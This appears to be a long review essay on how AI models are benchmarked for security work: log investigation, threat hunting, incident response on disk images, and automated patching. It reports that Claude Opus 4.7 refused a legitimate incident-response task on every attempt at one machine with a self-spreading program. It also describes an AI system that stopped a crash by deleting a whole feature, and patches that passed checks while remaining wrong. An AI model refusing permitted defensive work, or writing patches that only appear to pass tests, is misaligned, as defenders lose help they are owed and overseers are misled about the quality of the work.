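Here is a paraphrased question from ExCyTIn-Bench: *An incident included a sign-in from an anonymous network address at 11:01 on 17 July 2024. What is the identifier of the account involved in the suspicious inbox rule?* An inbox rule files, forwards or deletes email automatically, and intruders use such rules to hide signs of their activity.

GPT-4o answered this correctly. It guessed a column name, got an error, looked up the correct name and found the user in the sign-in log. It followed the user's emails to an alert about a malicious link, then submitted the account identifier that appeared repeatedly in the evidence for that alert.

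The answer is a string of digits too long to guess, so the model must have found it in the logs. This is good evidence that the model can explore an unfamiliar database, recover from errors and follow a clue from one table to another. Wu and colleagues present the run as an example of a valid alternative route, but in the published run the model never found a record of the inbox rule. It assumed that the account in the link alert was also the account behind the rule, which happened to be correct.

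*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) graded models' reasoning as well as their answers. Eight models read 216 excerpts from the logs of simulated attacks and judged how far each attack had got: preparation, execution, a visible result, or too little evidence to tell. They had to cite a record for every claim. For example, a web log that shows a request for a password file and a code meaning "success" proves only that the request arrived. To conclude that the intruder got the file, a model also needs a record of the command running and a network response that contains the data. The best model chose the right label 44.44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and some correct labels came with faulty reasoning.

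Even a model that answers the inbox question with perfect reasoning has done only part of an analyst's job. The question already states that an incident took place, when it happened, which address was involved and that somebody tampered with an inbox, whereas the parcel company's analyst began with only an alert that might have been false. Because every question has an answer, a model never gets credit for concluding that nothing is wrong, and the score contains no false-alarm rate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast with its own test, ALERT-BENCH, in which a model must dismiss or escalate alerts, some of which come from harmless activity. Threat hunting differs from both answering these questions and sorting alerts.

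Removing the answer options also makes a difference. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) used sandbox runs of 49 malware samples and replays of five real attack campaigns, in which two analysts had labelled the evidence that mattered. The models had to extract that evidence without a list to choose from, as an analyst reading a sandbox report does. They separated malicious traces from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, but they recovered only a fraction of the labelled traces and struggled to support their claims with evidence.

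### A test that supplies the workflow

Analysts use what they learn about an attacker's methods to decide how urgent the attack is, and then how to respond. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents CyberTeam, a test built around this sequence. It links 30 tasks in four stages: identifying the attacker, analysing the attacker's behaviour, setting priorities and recommending a response. The output of one stage becomes input to the next.

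CyberTeam also uses nine modules to prescribe how the model should do each task. To identify an attacker, for example, the model extracts names from the text, retrieves related documents and matches the names to known groups. The model still decides which tasks to perform at each stage.

According to the conference slides for *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, models did much better with this workflow than with open-ended reasoning, although the slides illustrate the gap with only one model, GPT-5.1, on one task. The reported scores are 94.1% for identifying the attacker, 88.6% for reconstructing the order of events and 88.7% for writing patches. These percentages aren't directly comparable. The first measures whether the model named the right groups, the second how closely its account resembles a reference text, and the third whether the patch passes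 a test. An account that gets a crucial time wrong can still score well on the second measure.

The high scores also reflect an easier starting point. Meng and colleagues call the work threat hunting, but the "threat log" in their printed example is a paragraph of prose describing how a phishing email delivered a malicious document, which stole credentials and spread to other machines. Someone has already done the investigation, and the model only has to organise the findings. In the tests reported in the slides, replacing 10% of the text with misleading paraphrases lowered scores much more than scrambling 10% of the characters. This is a concern for a SOC, where first reports of an incident are often clearly written but wrong.

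CyberTeam is therefore best understood as a test of a model together with a procedure. That might be realistic for a SOC that already works from written playbooks. The scores are weaker evidence of how well a model would handle an attack that doesn't fit the procedure, or how well it would do if it had to devise its own procedure.

### Why evaluators keep writing question sets

Once a set of questions with fixed answers exists, testing another model requires no live network, attackers or panel of experts to read the answers. Two laboratories can run the same questions and compare results. Microsoft's evaluators could find the bug in CyberSOCEval because the code was public. This is a strong argument for open tests, although publishing the questions makes contamination more likely.

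Large question sets can also detect fairly small differences in scores. A score of 30% on 609 questions has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, if the questions are independent. Many of them share a sandbox report, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider. ExCyTIn-Bench has almost as many test questions, but they come from only eight attacks. One attack has just 11 questions, so a single answer changes that attack's score by nine points.

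Deason and colleagues advise using their scores to compare models rather than to predict how often a model will be right in a particular SOC. That is sensible, but low scores can still help rule models out, since a model that can't find an account when told the incident, the time and the address is unlikely to do better without those hints. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is ready for the job.

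A year after helping to write a public test, CrowdStrike makes a stronger complaint about such tests in general. Its *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that they don't measure whether a model can detect real attackers in real telemetry, and that a bank and a hospital need different tests. CrowdStrike sells access to knowledge about real attackers, but organisations don't have to take its word for the second point. They can build their own tests with Wu and colleagues' method, which needs only a store of logs and a set of alerts that name the accounts and machines involved. A hospital could generate questions from its own past incidents, keep them private and use them to test every model it considers buying.

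## Searching recorded intrusions without hints

Two tests from 2026 come closer to threat hunting than question sets do. A model searches a large store of logs in the Cyber Defense Benchmark and a copy of a hacked computer's disk in SecRespond. Both tests use finished attacks, so the intruder never reacts to the search.

### The Cyber Defense Benchmark

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) describes a test from Simbian, a company that sells AI agents for security work. The researchers took 106 procedures from a public collection of recorded attacks on Windows computers. They classified these using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods by purpose. Each purpose, such as getting in, moving to another machine or collecting data, is called a tactic.

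A simulator combines the recordings into 26 campaigns, which together use 105 of the 106 procedures. Each campaign becomes a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks*, 1% to 5% of the records are malicious.

The model gets the database but no questions. It writes a SQL query, reads the result and writes another. When it classifies a record as malicious, it submits the record's exact time, and a program checks it against the answer key.

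Because the recordings are public, models may have trained on them. The simulator therefore shifts all the times and disguises names, such as those of accounts and machines, so that remembered answers are useless. A model might still recognise a well-known attack command, as a good analyst would.

This precaution matters. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on BOTS v1, a set of questions about two recorded intrusions that the software company Splunk published in 2017. Some models could still answer a substantial share of the questions without tools, and so without any access to the logs.

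The answer key comes from Sigma rules, detection rules that security staff share in an open format. Using these rules avoids a timing problem that arises when evaluators work from an attacker's written notes. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that the times in such notes often differed by seconds from the times in the logs, so the two had to be matched by hand.

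*A Cascade Approach for APT Campaign Attribution in System Event Logs* (2024), however, reports that expert-written Sigma rules covered only part of the attackers' behaviour in five synthetic campaigns. If the rules used here also miss some behaviour, a model gets no credit for finding a malicious record that no rule matches. A program that ran the same rules over the database would presumably score close to 100%, and a SOC that already runs them would gain little from a model that finds what they already catch.

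### Why the published scores differ

The latest version of the paper, from 23 April 2026, reports on five models in its abstract: two versions of Gemini (3 Flash and 3.1 Pro), Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of malicious events on average. No model found every event in any run. To pass, a model has to find at least half of the events in every tactic, which Chona and colleagues call the minimum for working unsupervised in a SOC. Opus 4.6 managed this for 5 of 13 tactics and the other four models for none. (The same abstract counts 12 tactics when it describes the recordings.)

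Press reports describe 11 models and a best score of 46%. The number of models is larger because the leaderboard was updated to include newer ones, according to a comment on the latest version. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* lists Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2 among the additions. Opus 4.6 still came first, ahead of the newer Opus 4.7.

The 46% is a separate measure from the share of flags found. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports both for Opus 4.6, with a "coverage score" of 0.46 and 4.49% of flags found. The 4.49% is equivalent to the paper's 3.8% but probably comes from a different set of runs. Coverage appears to be an average over tactics, since MSSP Alert reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 46% and The Indian Express reports that it covered roughly half of the attack stages.

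A model's average detection rate across tactics can be far higher than the share of all events it finds. Suppose an intruder generates 2,000 events by scanning the network and 4 by stealing a password. A model that flags 20 of the scanning events and all 4 of the password theft events has found 1.2% of the total, but its average over the two tactics is about 50%.

Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, told The Indian Express that the best model had found "44-45 out of 100" flags, but the same article puts the share of malicious events found at 4 to 5%. Kumar's figure makes sense only as a rough version of the coverage score.

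### How much of the failure is due to the harness

The models worked in a simple loop called ReAct, in which a model reasons about what to do, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. According to The Indian Express, the model saw only 10 log entries at a time, and in an average run Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events and reported 113 of them.

If 113 events were about 4.5% of the total, an average database held roughly 2,500 malicious events. Opus 4.6 therefore saw only about 6% of them but reported 71% of those it saw, so most of the events it missed were ones it never looked at. Even if every query had returned 10 malicious entries, it would have needed about 250 queries to see them all, unless it packed many timestamps into a single row. An analyst who has identified a malicious program can search for everything it did and mark the whole result, but this is slow when each query returns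 only 10 entries.

The harness doesn't explain all the missed attacks. Ten entries are enough to show at least one record of any kind of attack, yet MSSP Alert reports that every model missed entire categories. Opus 4.6 also failed to report 46 malicious events it had seen.

A simple loop can work well when somebody else supplies the questions. Kassianik and colleagues used one for BOTS v1, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points. But for 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers supplied findings from earlier questions, and a model that answered wrongly lost some points but got a hint. Some models also already knew some of the answers. The comparison with searches without hints is loose because the models and logs were different, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is deciding what to look for. Meng and colleagues got higher scores by prescribing a workflow, which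 also suggests this.

Simbian draws a similar conclusion and sells a product based on it. When it released an earlier test in 2025, it argued that the framework around a model matters more than the model (Security Boulevard, *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry's First Benchmark*, 2025). In 2026 it said that models need a "sophisticated harness" and that it had reached "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" using some of these techniques. In the statement, quoted by SecurityBrief US, Simbian doesn't define accuracy, give the number of cases or say who decided which answers were right.

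If accuracy here means the share of records classified correctly, a program that never flagged anything would score 95% to 99% on the benchmark's databases. Simbian may have measured something harder, such as verdicts on alerts, but this is unclear from the statement.

Simbian could support the claim by publishing its agent's score on its own benchmark. It had a good opportunity in August 2026, when it launched a threat-hunting agent. Help Net Security's *Simbian adds AI threat hunting agent to expand autonomous SecOps platform* (2026) reports a promise of "superhuman results" and praise from a security manager at a chip company, but no benchmark score. A better harness would plausibly raise the scores a good deal, but the 95% claim is unsupported.

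### SecRespond

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the work that follows a break-in. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, set up ten cloud computers, attacked each one over a network and saved a copy of its disk. They call these copies cyber ranges, although nothing in them is running. They chose attacks that resembled what they had seen on 372 real compromised machines. In most of them, the intruder installs a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency.

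The model gets the disk, the alerts that a security product raised during the attack, and the results of scans for known flaws and weak settings. It can search the disk with ordinary commands but can't change anything. It has to write reports on the intrusion, the flaws and the settings, along with a plan for repairing the machine.

The researchers divided a good response to the ten attacks into 280 checkpoints, such as finding a particular backdoor. Most checkpoints carry two scores:

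- Detection is worth up to three points, one each for finding the problem, citing specific evidence and linking the problem to the right cause.
- The repair plan is worth up to two points, one for a correct fix and one for a complete fix.

A report that includes made-up evidence gets a detection score of zero, and one that gives dangerous advice without a warning gets a plan score of zero. Three models grade every report, and the final score is the average of their scores.

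All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning, and none got full marks on any of the ten machines. These are some of the results:

| Model | Detection | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine machines) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

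Opus 4.7 came first partly because the researchers left the tenth machine out of its average. It had refused the task on every attempt at that machine, which contained a self-spreading program, so a company with that kind of infection would have got no report. If the researchers had counted the refusal as zero, its detection score would have been 71.1%, and it would have come eighth.

The plan scores also need careful reading, because nobody carried out the plans and the scores reflect only how good they looked to the graders. To earn the point for a complete fix, a plan must include steps to verify the repair and must consider side effects. The instructions for the Linux machines, eight of the ten, ask for a structured and prioritised plan but don't mention verification. Some of the gap between detection and planning may therefore come from a requirement that the models weren't told about.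 Other omissions are harder to excuse. The plans often included removing a malicious program but not replacing the passwords that the intruder had stolen.

Wang and colleagues also ran a conventional scanner, which compares a disk with lists of known malware, flaws and bad settings. It scored 43.6% on finding the intruder's files and other traces, but only 2.1% on finding persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder survive a restart or a clean-up. The weakest model scored 38.4% on persistence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models had the alerts as well as the disk, while the scanner had only the disk. It still helps correct the idea that models fail at defence, because a SOC has to choose between existing tools.

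Neither test covers Claude Opus 4.8 or the GPT-5.6 models, which Kassianik and colleagues tried on BOTS v1 in July. SecRespond's results suggest that scores go out of date quickly. GLM-5.1 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5 on detection and 13 points higher on planning. But Kimi K2.6 wrote worse plans than Kimi K2.5.

### Problems with an alert and problems without one

In SecRespond, 30% to 40% of the intruder's actions set off alerts, and the rest only leave traces on the disk. This design shows what models do once the alerts run out.

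On one machine, the intruder guessed the administrator's password, installed a cryptominer and set up three ways to keep it running. One was an entry in the crontab, a file that lists commands for the computer to run on a schedule. Another was a line in .bashrc, a file that runs whenever the user opens a command window. Both are plain text files that a model can read with a single command. All 23 models got full marks for detecting the crontab entry, which had set off an alert, but 15 scored zero on the .bashrc line, which had not. Hardly any model searched the whole disk for such mechanisms, as a separate checkpoint required.

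Models can also find a problem that no alert points to. On another machine, the intruder broke in through Redis, a database program, and used it to add a key that allowed logins as administrator. The only two alerts were about a remote connection that the intruder opened later, yet every model found the key. Adding a key is a well-known way to exploit an open Redis server, so once a model had worked out how the intruder got in, the key was a natural next thing to check. Only two models reported another problem on the same machine, an account with dangerously broad powers that had nothing to do with the break-in. Models seem to trace an intruder's steps well, including steps that set off no alert, but rarely look for unrelated problems.

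Different models also miss different things. All four GPT models found the .bashrc entry, and on a third machine they were the only ones to find two silent backdoors, but their repair plans were among the worst. A SOC might therefore do better with two models from different developers than with two runs of the same model.

Wang and colleagues gave some of the models written instructions, based on an incident-response team's practice, to find out whether the models lacked skill or only a routine to follow. The instructions described how to investigate and lay out a plan, but contained no answers. For persistence, Opus 4.7's detection score rose from 68% to 88% and its plan score from 49% to 75%. On the machine with the guessed password, GPT-5.4's plan score rose from 26% to 83%.

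These are large gains from a text file, and they are better evidence that what surrounds a model matters than Simbian's claim is. They may still be somewhat inflated, because the same team wrote the instructions and the checkpoints, and the instructions' templates for reports and plans may have prompted models to mention things the graders were looking for. The instructions also lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another, perhaps because the model stopped at the end of the list.

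### One intrusion scored both ways

Suppose the parcel company's intruder also scans the network for machines before connecting to the file server. Before leaving, the intruder sets up a scheduled task that opens a way back in every night. Two models search the logs, which now contain 2,000 malicious records.

| Step | Malicious records | Flagged by model A | Flagged by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
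| Signing in without a password | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading the configuration file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scanning the network | 1,500 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Connecting to the file server | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying the database | 495 | 5 | 495 |
| Setting up the scheduled task | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of events flagged** | | **0.9%** | **99.75%** |
| **Checkpoint score for detection** | | **83%** | **22%** |

In the checkpoint score, each step is a checkpoint worth up to three points. Model A gets full marks for five steps. Model B finds two steps, with evidence for both, but doesn't identify what caused them, so it gets two points for each.

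Event scoring puts model B far ahead, although it didn't identify how the intruder got in. Checkpoint scoring ranks model A higher, and model A's findings would let the company repair the portal and change the file server's password. But model A missed the scheduled task, so the intruder would be back the next night. Its score of 83% doesn't reflect how serious this omission is, because checkpoint scoring deducts no more for missing the task than for missing the scan.

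The number of records an analyst needs depends on the purpose. Ten records of a scan are as useful as 1,500. If the company has to notify the customers whose data the intruder took, it needs every record of the copying. To keep the intruder out, it needs only one record of each way the intruder could get back in, but it has to find them all.

Event-level scoring therefore suits a test of how fully a model can document a theft, but as a general measure of defence it mostly rewards listing whichever activity produced the most records. The benchmark's pass mark has the same weakness, because a model that understood the whole intrusion but listed only ten of the scanning records would fail for finding less than half of that tactic's records.

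For this reason, the 3.8% figure is weak evidence that models can't defend a network. The models missed entire categories, which is stronger evidence, but only that in April 2026 leading models in a simple harness weren't ready to hunt for intruders unsupervised. The paper's abstract gives no score for human analysts, so it doesn't show how far the models were behind people.

Both tests provide little information about false alarms. The benchmark's headline figures measure only recall. In SecRespond, every machine has an intruder and nearly every checkpoint concerns a real problem, so a model that mistakes a harmless script for a backdoor usually loses no points.

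### Stopping too early

Black Hat MEA points out that a threat hunter gets no signal that the job is done, unlike an attacker who captures a hidden value. The hunter also doesn't know how many malicious events there are to find.

Models seem to deal with this by stopping once they have a convincing explanation. In SecRespond, they explained the alerts, traced the attack back to its start and wrote their reports with much of the disk unexamined. This is dangerous in incident response because a report that explains every alert looks complete. The parcel company would reasonably assume from model A's report that the intruder was gone.

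Letting a model search for longer may not help. On BOTS v1, Kassianik and colleagues found that the strongest models had nearly reached their final scores within about 20 tool calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash used more than 100 and did worse. When the researchers doubled its budget to $4.20 a question, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. Those questions had definite answers, so extra searching might help more in an open-ended hunt, but only if the model looks somewhere new.

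For each malicious event that a model fails to report, an evaluator can separate the possible causes by recording whether the model saw the event, whether it dismissed it, and whether the search ended by choice or because the budget ran out. Simbian's figures of 159 events seen and 113 reported provide part of this information. A model that never saw the event may need a better routine or better search tools, while one that saw the event and dismissed it more likely has a problem with its judgement.

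Such a test also needs some systems with no intruder, where the correct result is to report no intrusion. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* includes ten harmless scenarios in its classification task. Five of them are one-minute stretches of logs from machines with no recorded attack. A minute of logs is too short to test a long search, but an evaluator could use a month of logs or a whole disk from such a machine.

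## Finding and repairing flaws, with the repair tested by running the code

A model's code patch is easier to check than SecRespond's repair plans, which nobody carried out. An evaluator can apply the patch, run the program and see whether the flaw is gone and the program still works.

### How to grade a patch

Suppose the parcel company's portal lets business customers upload a list of deliveries. The program that reads the list sets aside space for a 100-character note to the driver. Someone uploads a list with a 5,000-character note, and the program writes past the end of that space and crashes. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of flaw to take over a server. A model gets the code, the list and the crash report, and has to write a patch.

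A thorough evaluator then takes six steps:

1. Apply the patch to a clean copy of the code.
2. Build the program, which fails if the patch contains invalid code.
3. Rerun the input that caused the failure, in this case the uploaded file.
4. Run the project's normal tests, which its programmers wrote to check that features work.
5. Try variants of the input, such as a 101-character note or a long note on the last parcel.
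6. Have a person who knows the code review the patch.

Suppose the model's patch deletes the code that reads the notes. The program builds, and the file loads without a crash. The normal tests also pass, because they count the parcels and compare the addresses but don't check the notes. The variants don't cause a crash either, because the code they target is gone. The patch gets through five steps even though drivers no longer have the notes that tell them which door to use.

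If no human reviews the repair, the evaluator has to check for deleted features by running ordinary files through the patched program and comparing the output with that of a correctly repaired copy. Testing with variants catches the opposite mistake, a repair that is too narrow.

| Check | Rejects notes over 4,000 characters | Deletes the notes | Sets aside enough space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program builds | Pass | Pass | Pass |
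| Original file | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Normal tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Variants | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Output on ordinary files | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that stopped a crash in nDPI, a tool for identifying network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

### What the later checks do to the scores

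PatchBench has 213 repair tasks from 32 projects written in C or C++. The researchers generated test inputs by fuzzing, in which a program produces large numbers of inputs, mostly by altering existing ones. Inputs that crashed the flawed program but not a correctly repaired copy became variants, and those that crashed neither became ordinary inputs. A patched program had to run every variant without crashing, match the repaired copy's output on the ordinary inputs and pass the project's own tests.

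The researchers tested 11 combinations of model and harness. On average, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. Some of the results were:

| System | Stops the original crash | Also stops the variants | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
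| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Checking whether a repair stops the original crash does not reliably show even which system is better. GPT-5 is 18 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on that check but slightly behind it overall. When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task, the best system's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

The gap would probably be smaller for a typical set of flaws. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, because models tend to patch wherever the program crashed. In an older test, one part of mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, packed data wrongly, and another part crashed when it read the data. An AI system added a check at the point of the crash but didn't fix the packing. A similar command could therefore still cause a crash, and other commands ran normally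 but used the wrong values.

Some bad patches passed even the full set of checks. The researchers reviewed patches that had passed and found that about 7% of those from Codex, and a similar share from another system, left part of the flaw's cause in place. A company with a newly discovered flaw would have more difficulty checking a patch, because it has no correctly repaired copy to compare with. It can compare the patched program with the flawed one, but a difference in output doesn't always mean the patch is bad, because a good repair is sometimes meant to change the output.

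### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most of the flaws were new, so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for the use of language models.

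According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of all those planted. A flaw counts toward these totals if any one of the seven systems found or patched it. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some accounts have lower percentages.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. DARPA published its figures while flaws were still being reported to the software's maintainers, which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues had access to the full contest records, but their group includes members of the winning team, two other finalist teams and the organisers.

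The scoring rules gave the most weight to work that would save a programmer the most time:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a code scanner's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the items about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A proof, patch or verdict earned full points if it was submitted immediately and half if it was submitted at the last minute. The penalties for inaccuracy were small. A team whose submissions on a challenge were 50% accurate lost 6% of its points there, and one at 40% lost 13%. The organisers kept these penalties small to leave room for experiment, but a volunteer maintainer would be less tolerant if half the patches they received were bad.

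The organisers improved the grading of patches between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for a patch, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, which provided variants that no team had chosen to suit its own patch. They also reviewed the patches by hand after the contest (*PatchIsland*, 2026), so a patch that only stopped the crash could still fail.

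Among the teams whose patch accuracy Zhang and colleagues discuss, the share of correct patches ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The top two teams, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, got 83.8% and 79.2% of their patches right. Shellphish filtered its patches strictly and got all of them right, but scored about a third as many patch points as Team Atlanta.

The final ranking is weak evidence of which team had the best repair technique. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for Trail of Bits, but several of the other systems broke down during the contest. One project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have stopped the second- and third-placed systems. Zhang and colleagues think that an unsophisticated system could have finished in the top three if it had kept running. Reliability also matters to a defender, but a buyer would want to know whether the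 score measured reliability or repair technique.

#### What a repair cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* labels this figure the cost per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. A team could therefore have several successes from one flaw, so repairing a flaw probably cost more than that.

The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one of them patched. The per-flaw figure is too high for a single system, because the teams duplicated one another's work and also found other flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

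#### Later models on the same flaws

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler AI systems, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38% of one system's and 46% of the other's were wrong.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with ten combinations of newer models and harnesses. The team read all 630 patches. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. The earlier figure pools three runs and the new ones come from a single run each, so the real improvement may be larger. But about 20% of the best combinations' patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong. The most common fault, found in 55 of the 145 wrong patches, was a change to the program's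 normal behavior.

There may be an easy way to reduce the problem. The team had a model choose between patches that different systems had written for the same flaw, without telling it which were correct. When the model had three candidates, the patches it chose were generally at least as good as those of the best single system, perhaps because a clumsy repair is easier to spot next to a clean one.

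#### What became of the systems

DARPA required the teams to release their systems as open source, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer exists. The researchers, mostly from Georgia Tech, built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary machines. They moved the winning system to it and found ten new flaws, three of them serious. Georgia Tech (2026) says the researchers are now working with the Linux Foundation and its security arm to standardise these systems.

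DARPA also offered $1.4 million for using the systems on important software. By March 2026 it had awarded $830,000 of this for work that uncovered 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest, and Theori, the team that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

General-purpose coding tools have caught up with the contest systems. Shen and colleagues ran the top three contest systems on PatchBench with 2026 models. Atlantis, which won the contest, passed every check on 48.4% of tasks, while Codex passed every check on 59.2% with as little as a quarter of the budget. Parts of Atlantis follow fixed procedures that made up for earlier models' weak planning, and Shen and colleagues think these procedures now hinder it.

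### CyberGym and the 15% figure

Much of the other evidence on repair starts from *CyberGym* (2025), the test of known flaws that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main version of the test, the model gets the code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the flawed program but not the repaired one, which shows that the model has found the right flaw and not some other way to crash the program. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains the harder and easier versions of the test. In the hardest, the model gets no description, and in the easiest it gets the crash report and the human repair as well as the description.

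When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best systems solved about 20% of the main version. By August 2026, leading systems were close to saturating it, according to depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), though depthfirst was introducing its own test. A CyberGym score doesn't measure repair, although step 3 requires an input that triggers the flaw.

Anthropic's 2025 patching experiment also used flaws from CyberGym. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the patches from a description of each flaw and information about the crash. Claude judged 15% of its own patches equivalent to the human repairs.

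The comparison produces false negatives by rejecting good patches that differ from the human repair. A programmer could fix the parcel company's delivery-note flaw by setting aside more space, cutting every note to 100 characters or refusing files with longer notes. If the human repair set aside more space, a grader looking for equivalence would reject the other two. If 400 of 1,000 patches were sound but only 150 of those took the same approach as the human repair, the score would be 15%, while the true success rate would be 40%.

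PatchBench also relies on a reference repair, but it compares how the programs behave on ordinary inputs. It would therefore accept all three repairs if ordinary notes are under 100 characters. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and found that all 18 were wrong.

Comparing a patch with a human repair can also be too generous, because human repairs sometimes contain mistakes. CyberGym led to the discovery of 18 incomplete repairs. An AI system might also have memorised a matching patch. On an older set of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of the patches from AI systems were extremely similar to the historical repairs, which they treat as a sign of memorisation. Some of this similarity is surely coincidence, since a flaw such as a missing size check has an obvious repair.

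Self-grading adds a different weakness, because a model that wrongly believes the fault lies where the program crashed will put its patch there and may then approve the patch for the same reason. Seeing the human repair should help, but the grader still has to understand why the two differ. Anthropic checked a sample of the highest-scoring patches by hand and found that they worked in the same way as repairs the projects had adopted, which is some evidence that the best-rated patches were good. The check did not cover the other 85%, where the false negatives would be. The 15% is best treated as an early and very rough estimate for a model that newer ones have since overtaken.

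### Finding, proving and repairing as separate tasks

Anthropic's experiment began with a description of the flaw, so it couldn't show whether Claude would have found the flaw itself. BountyBench, a 2025 test built from flaws that people had earned rewards for reporting, tests each stage separately. The model has to find a flaw in the Detect tasks, attack a specific flaw in the Exploit tasks, and repair one in the Patch tasks.

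Scoring detection and patching separately shows where a model needs help. A company with a long list of known flaws cares mostly about patching, while one about to release new code cares about detection. But the patching score overstates how many flaws a model can repair on its own, because the model must find them first. A model that finds 20% of flaws and can repair 80% of those it is told about will repair at most 20% unaided, and perhaps nearer 16%.

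*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and tests the whole sequence of finding, proving and repairing flaws, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. This is closer to what an unsupervised system would have to do. But if a model fails to find a flaw, the test can't show whether it could have repaired it, so the two designs are more useful together.

### Two company tests from August 2026

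#### dfbench

dfbench tests whether a model can audit a large body of code, find most of the flaws, avoid false alarms and do it cheaply. It doesn't test repair. Its 253 examples contain 910 real flaws in many programming languages, and some of the flaws involve several projects at once. The examples are private, the models have no internet access, and depthfirst removed examples where a model seemed to recognise a flaw from memory.

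The results chart covers recall from 20% to 70%, so even the best systems apparently missed roughly three flaws in ten. It covers costs from about $0.30 to $100 a task. depthfirst names GPT-5.6 Sol and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as strong performers.

Precision is harder to measure here than in a search of recorded logs. If a model reports a flaw that isn't in the answer key, it may have raised a false alarm or found a new flaw. For 27 of the examples, depthfirst therefore counts only what the model reports in one file. The file must belong to a popular project and contain a flaw that was made public and repaired, and it must then have gone nine months without further reports or changes. depthfirst reasons that, with so many people looking, any other flaw in that file would probably have been found. Its researchers also checked the unexpected reports from early runs by hand, which changed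 the precision by less than 5%.

This is a sensible solution, but it covers very little of the code. The median project in dfbench has 2,169 files, and false alarms in the files left out don't lower a model's precision, however many it raises.

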